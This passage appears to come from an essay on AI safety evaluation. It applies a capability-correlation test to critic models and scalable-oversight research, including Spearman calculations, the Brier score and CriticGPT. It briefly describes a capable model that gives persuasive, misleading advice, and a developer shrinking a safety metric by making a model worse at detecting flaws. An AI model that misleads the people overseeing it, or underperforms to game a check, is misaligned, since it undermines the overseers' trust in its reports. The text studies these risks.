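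| B | 35% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 85% |
| D | 50% | 65% |
| E | 70% | 75% |

The test uses Spearman's correlation, which for n models without ties is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

In the middle column, only C and D are out of order, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 90%. In the last column, the squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 30%. The first measure mostly tracks capability, but this is not true of the second, which is closer to what a rater needs to know about a critic's openness.

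Saunders and colleagues measured something like the second with their gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to name them. On summaries, the gap showed no trend as models grew, so it might pass the test, although five models are too few to be sure. Passing wouldn't make it a good safety measure, because a developer could shrink the gap by making the model worse at detecting flaws. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation isn't evidence of a benchmark's quality.

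The test also compares different models, whereas a critic study usually compares methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues describe this problem for the Brier score, which depends on both a model's accuracy and its calibration, or how well its confidence matches its chance of being right. Across chat models, the score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. They accept that it may still isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model. Similarly, size can't explain CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT-style models of equal size.

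The correlations for GPQA and QuALITY are also limited because they are based on how well models answer the questions alone. An oversight experiment can use the same questions to measure whether a person judges answers more accurately with a model's help than without it. A very capable model might score well and still give persuasive, misleading advice. To test critics fairly, researchers would need to measure how many more planted flaws people find with help from each of several dozen models, then compare those gains with the models' general capability.

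Ren and colleagues object to researchers using "scalable oversight" for methods that simply raise scores in mathematics. Their complaint fits some later work better than it fits OpenAI's original experiments, in which OpenAI at least counted the flaws that people found. CTRL comes close to what they describe, since its researchers applied the term to a method in which software did the judging.
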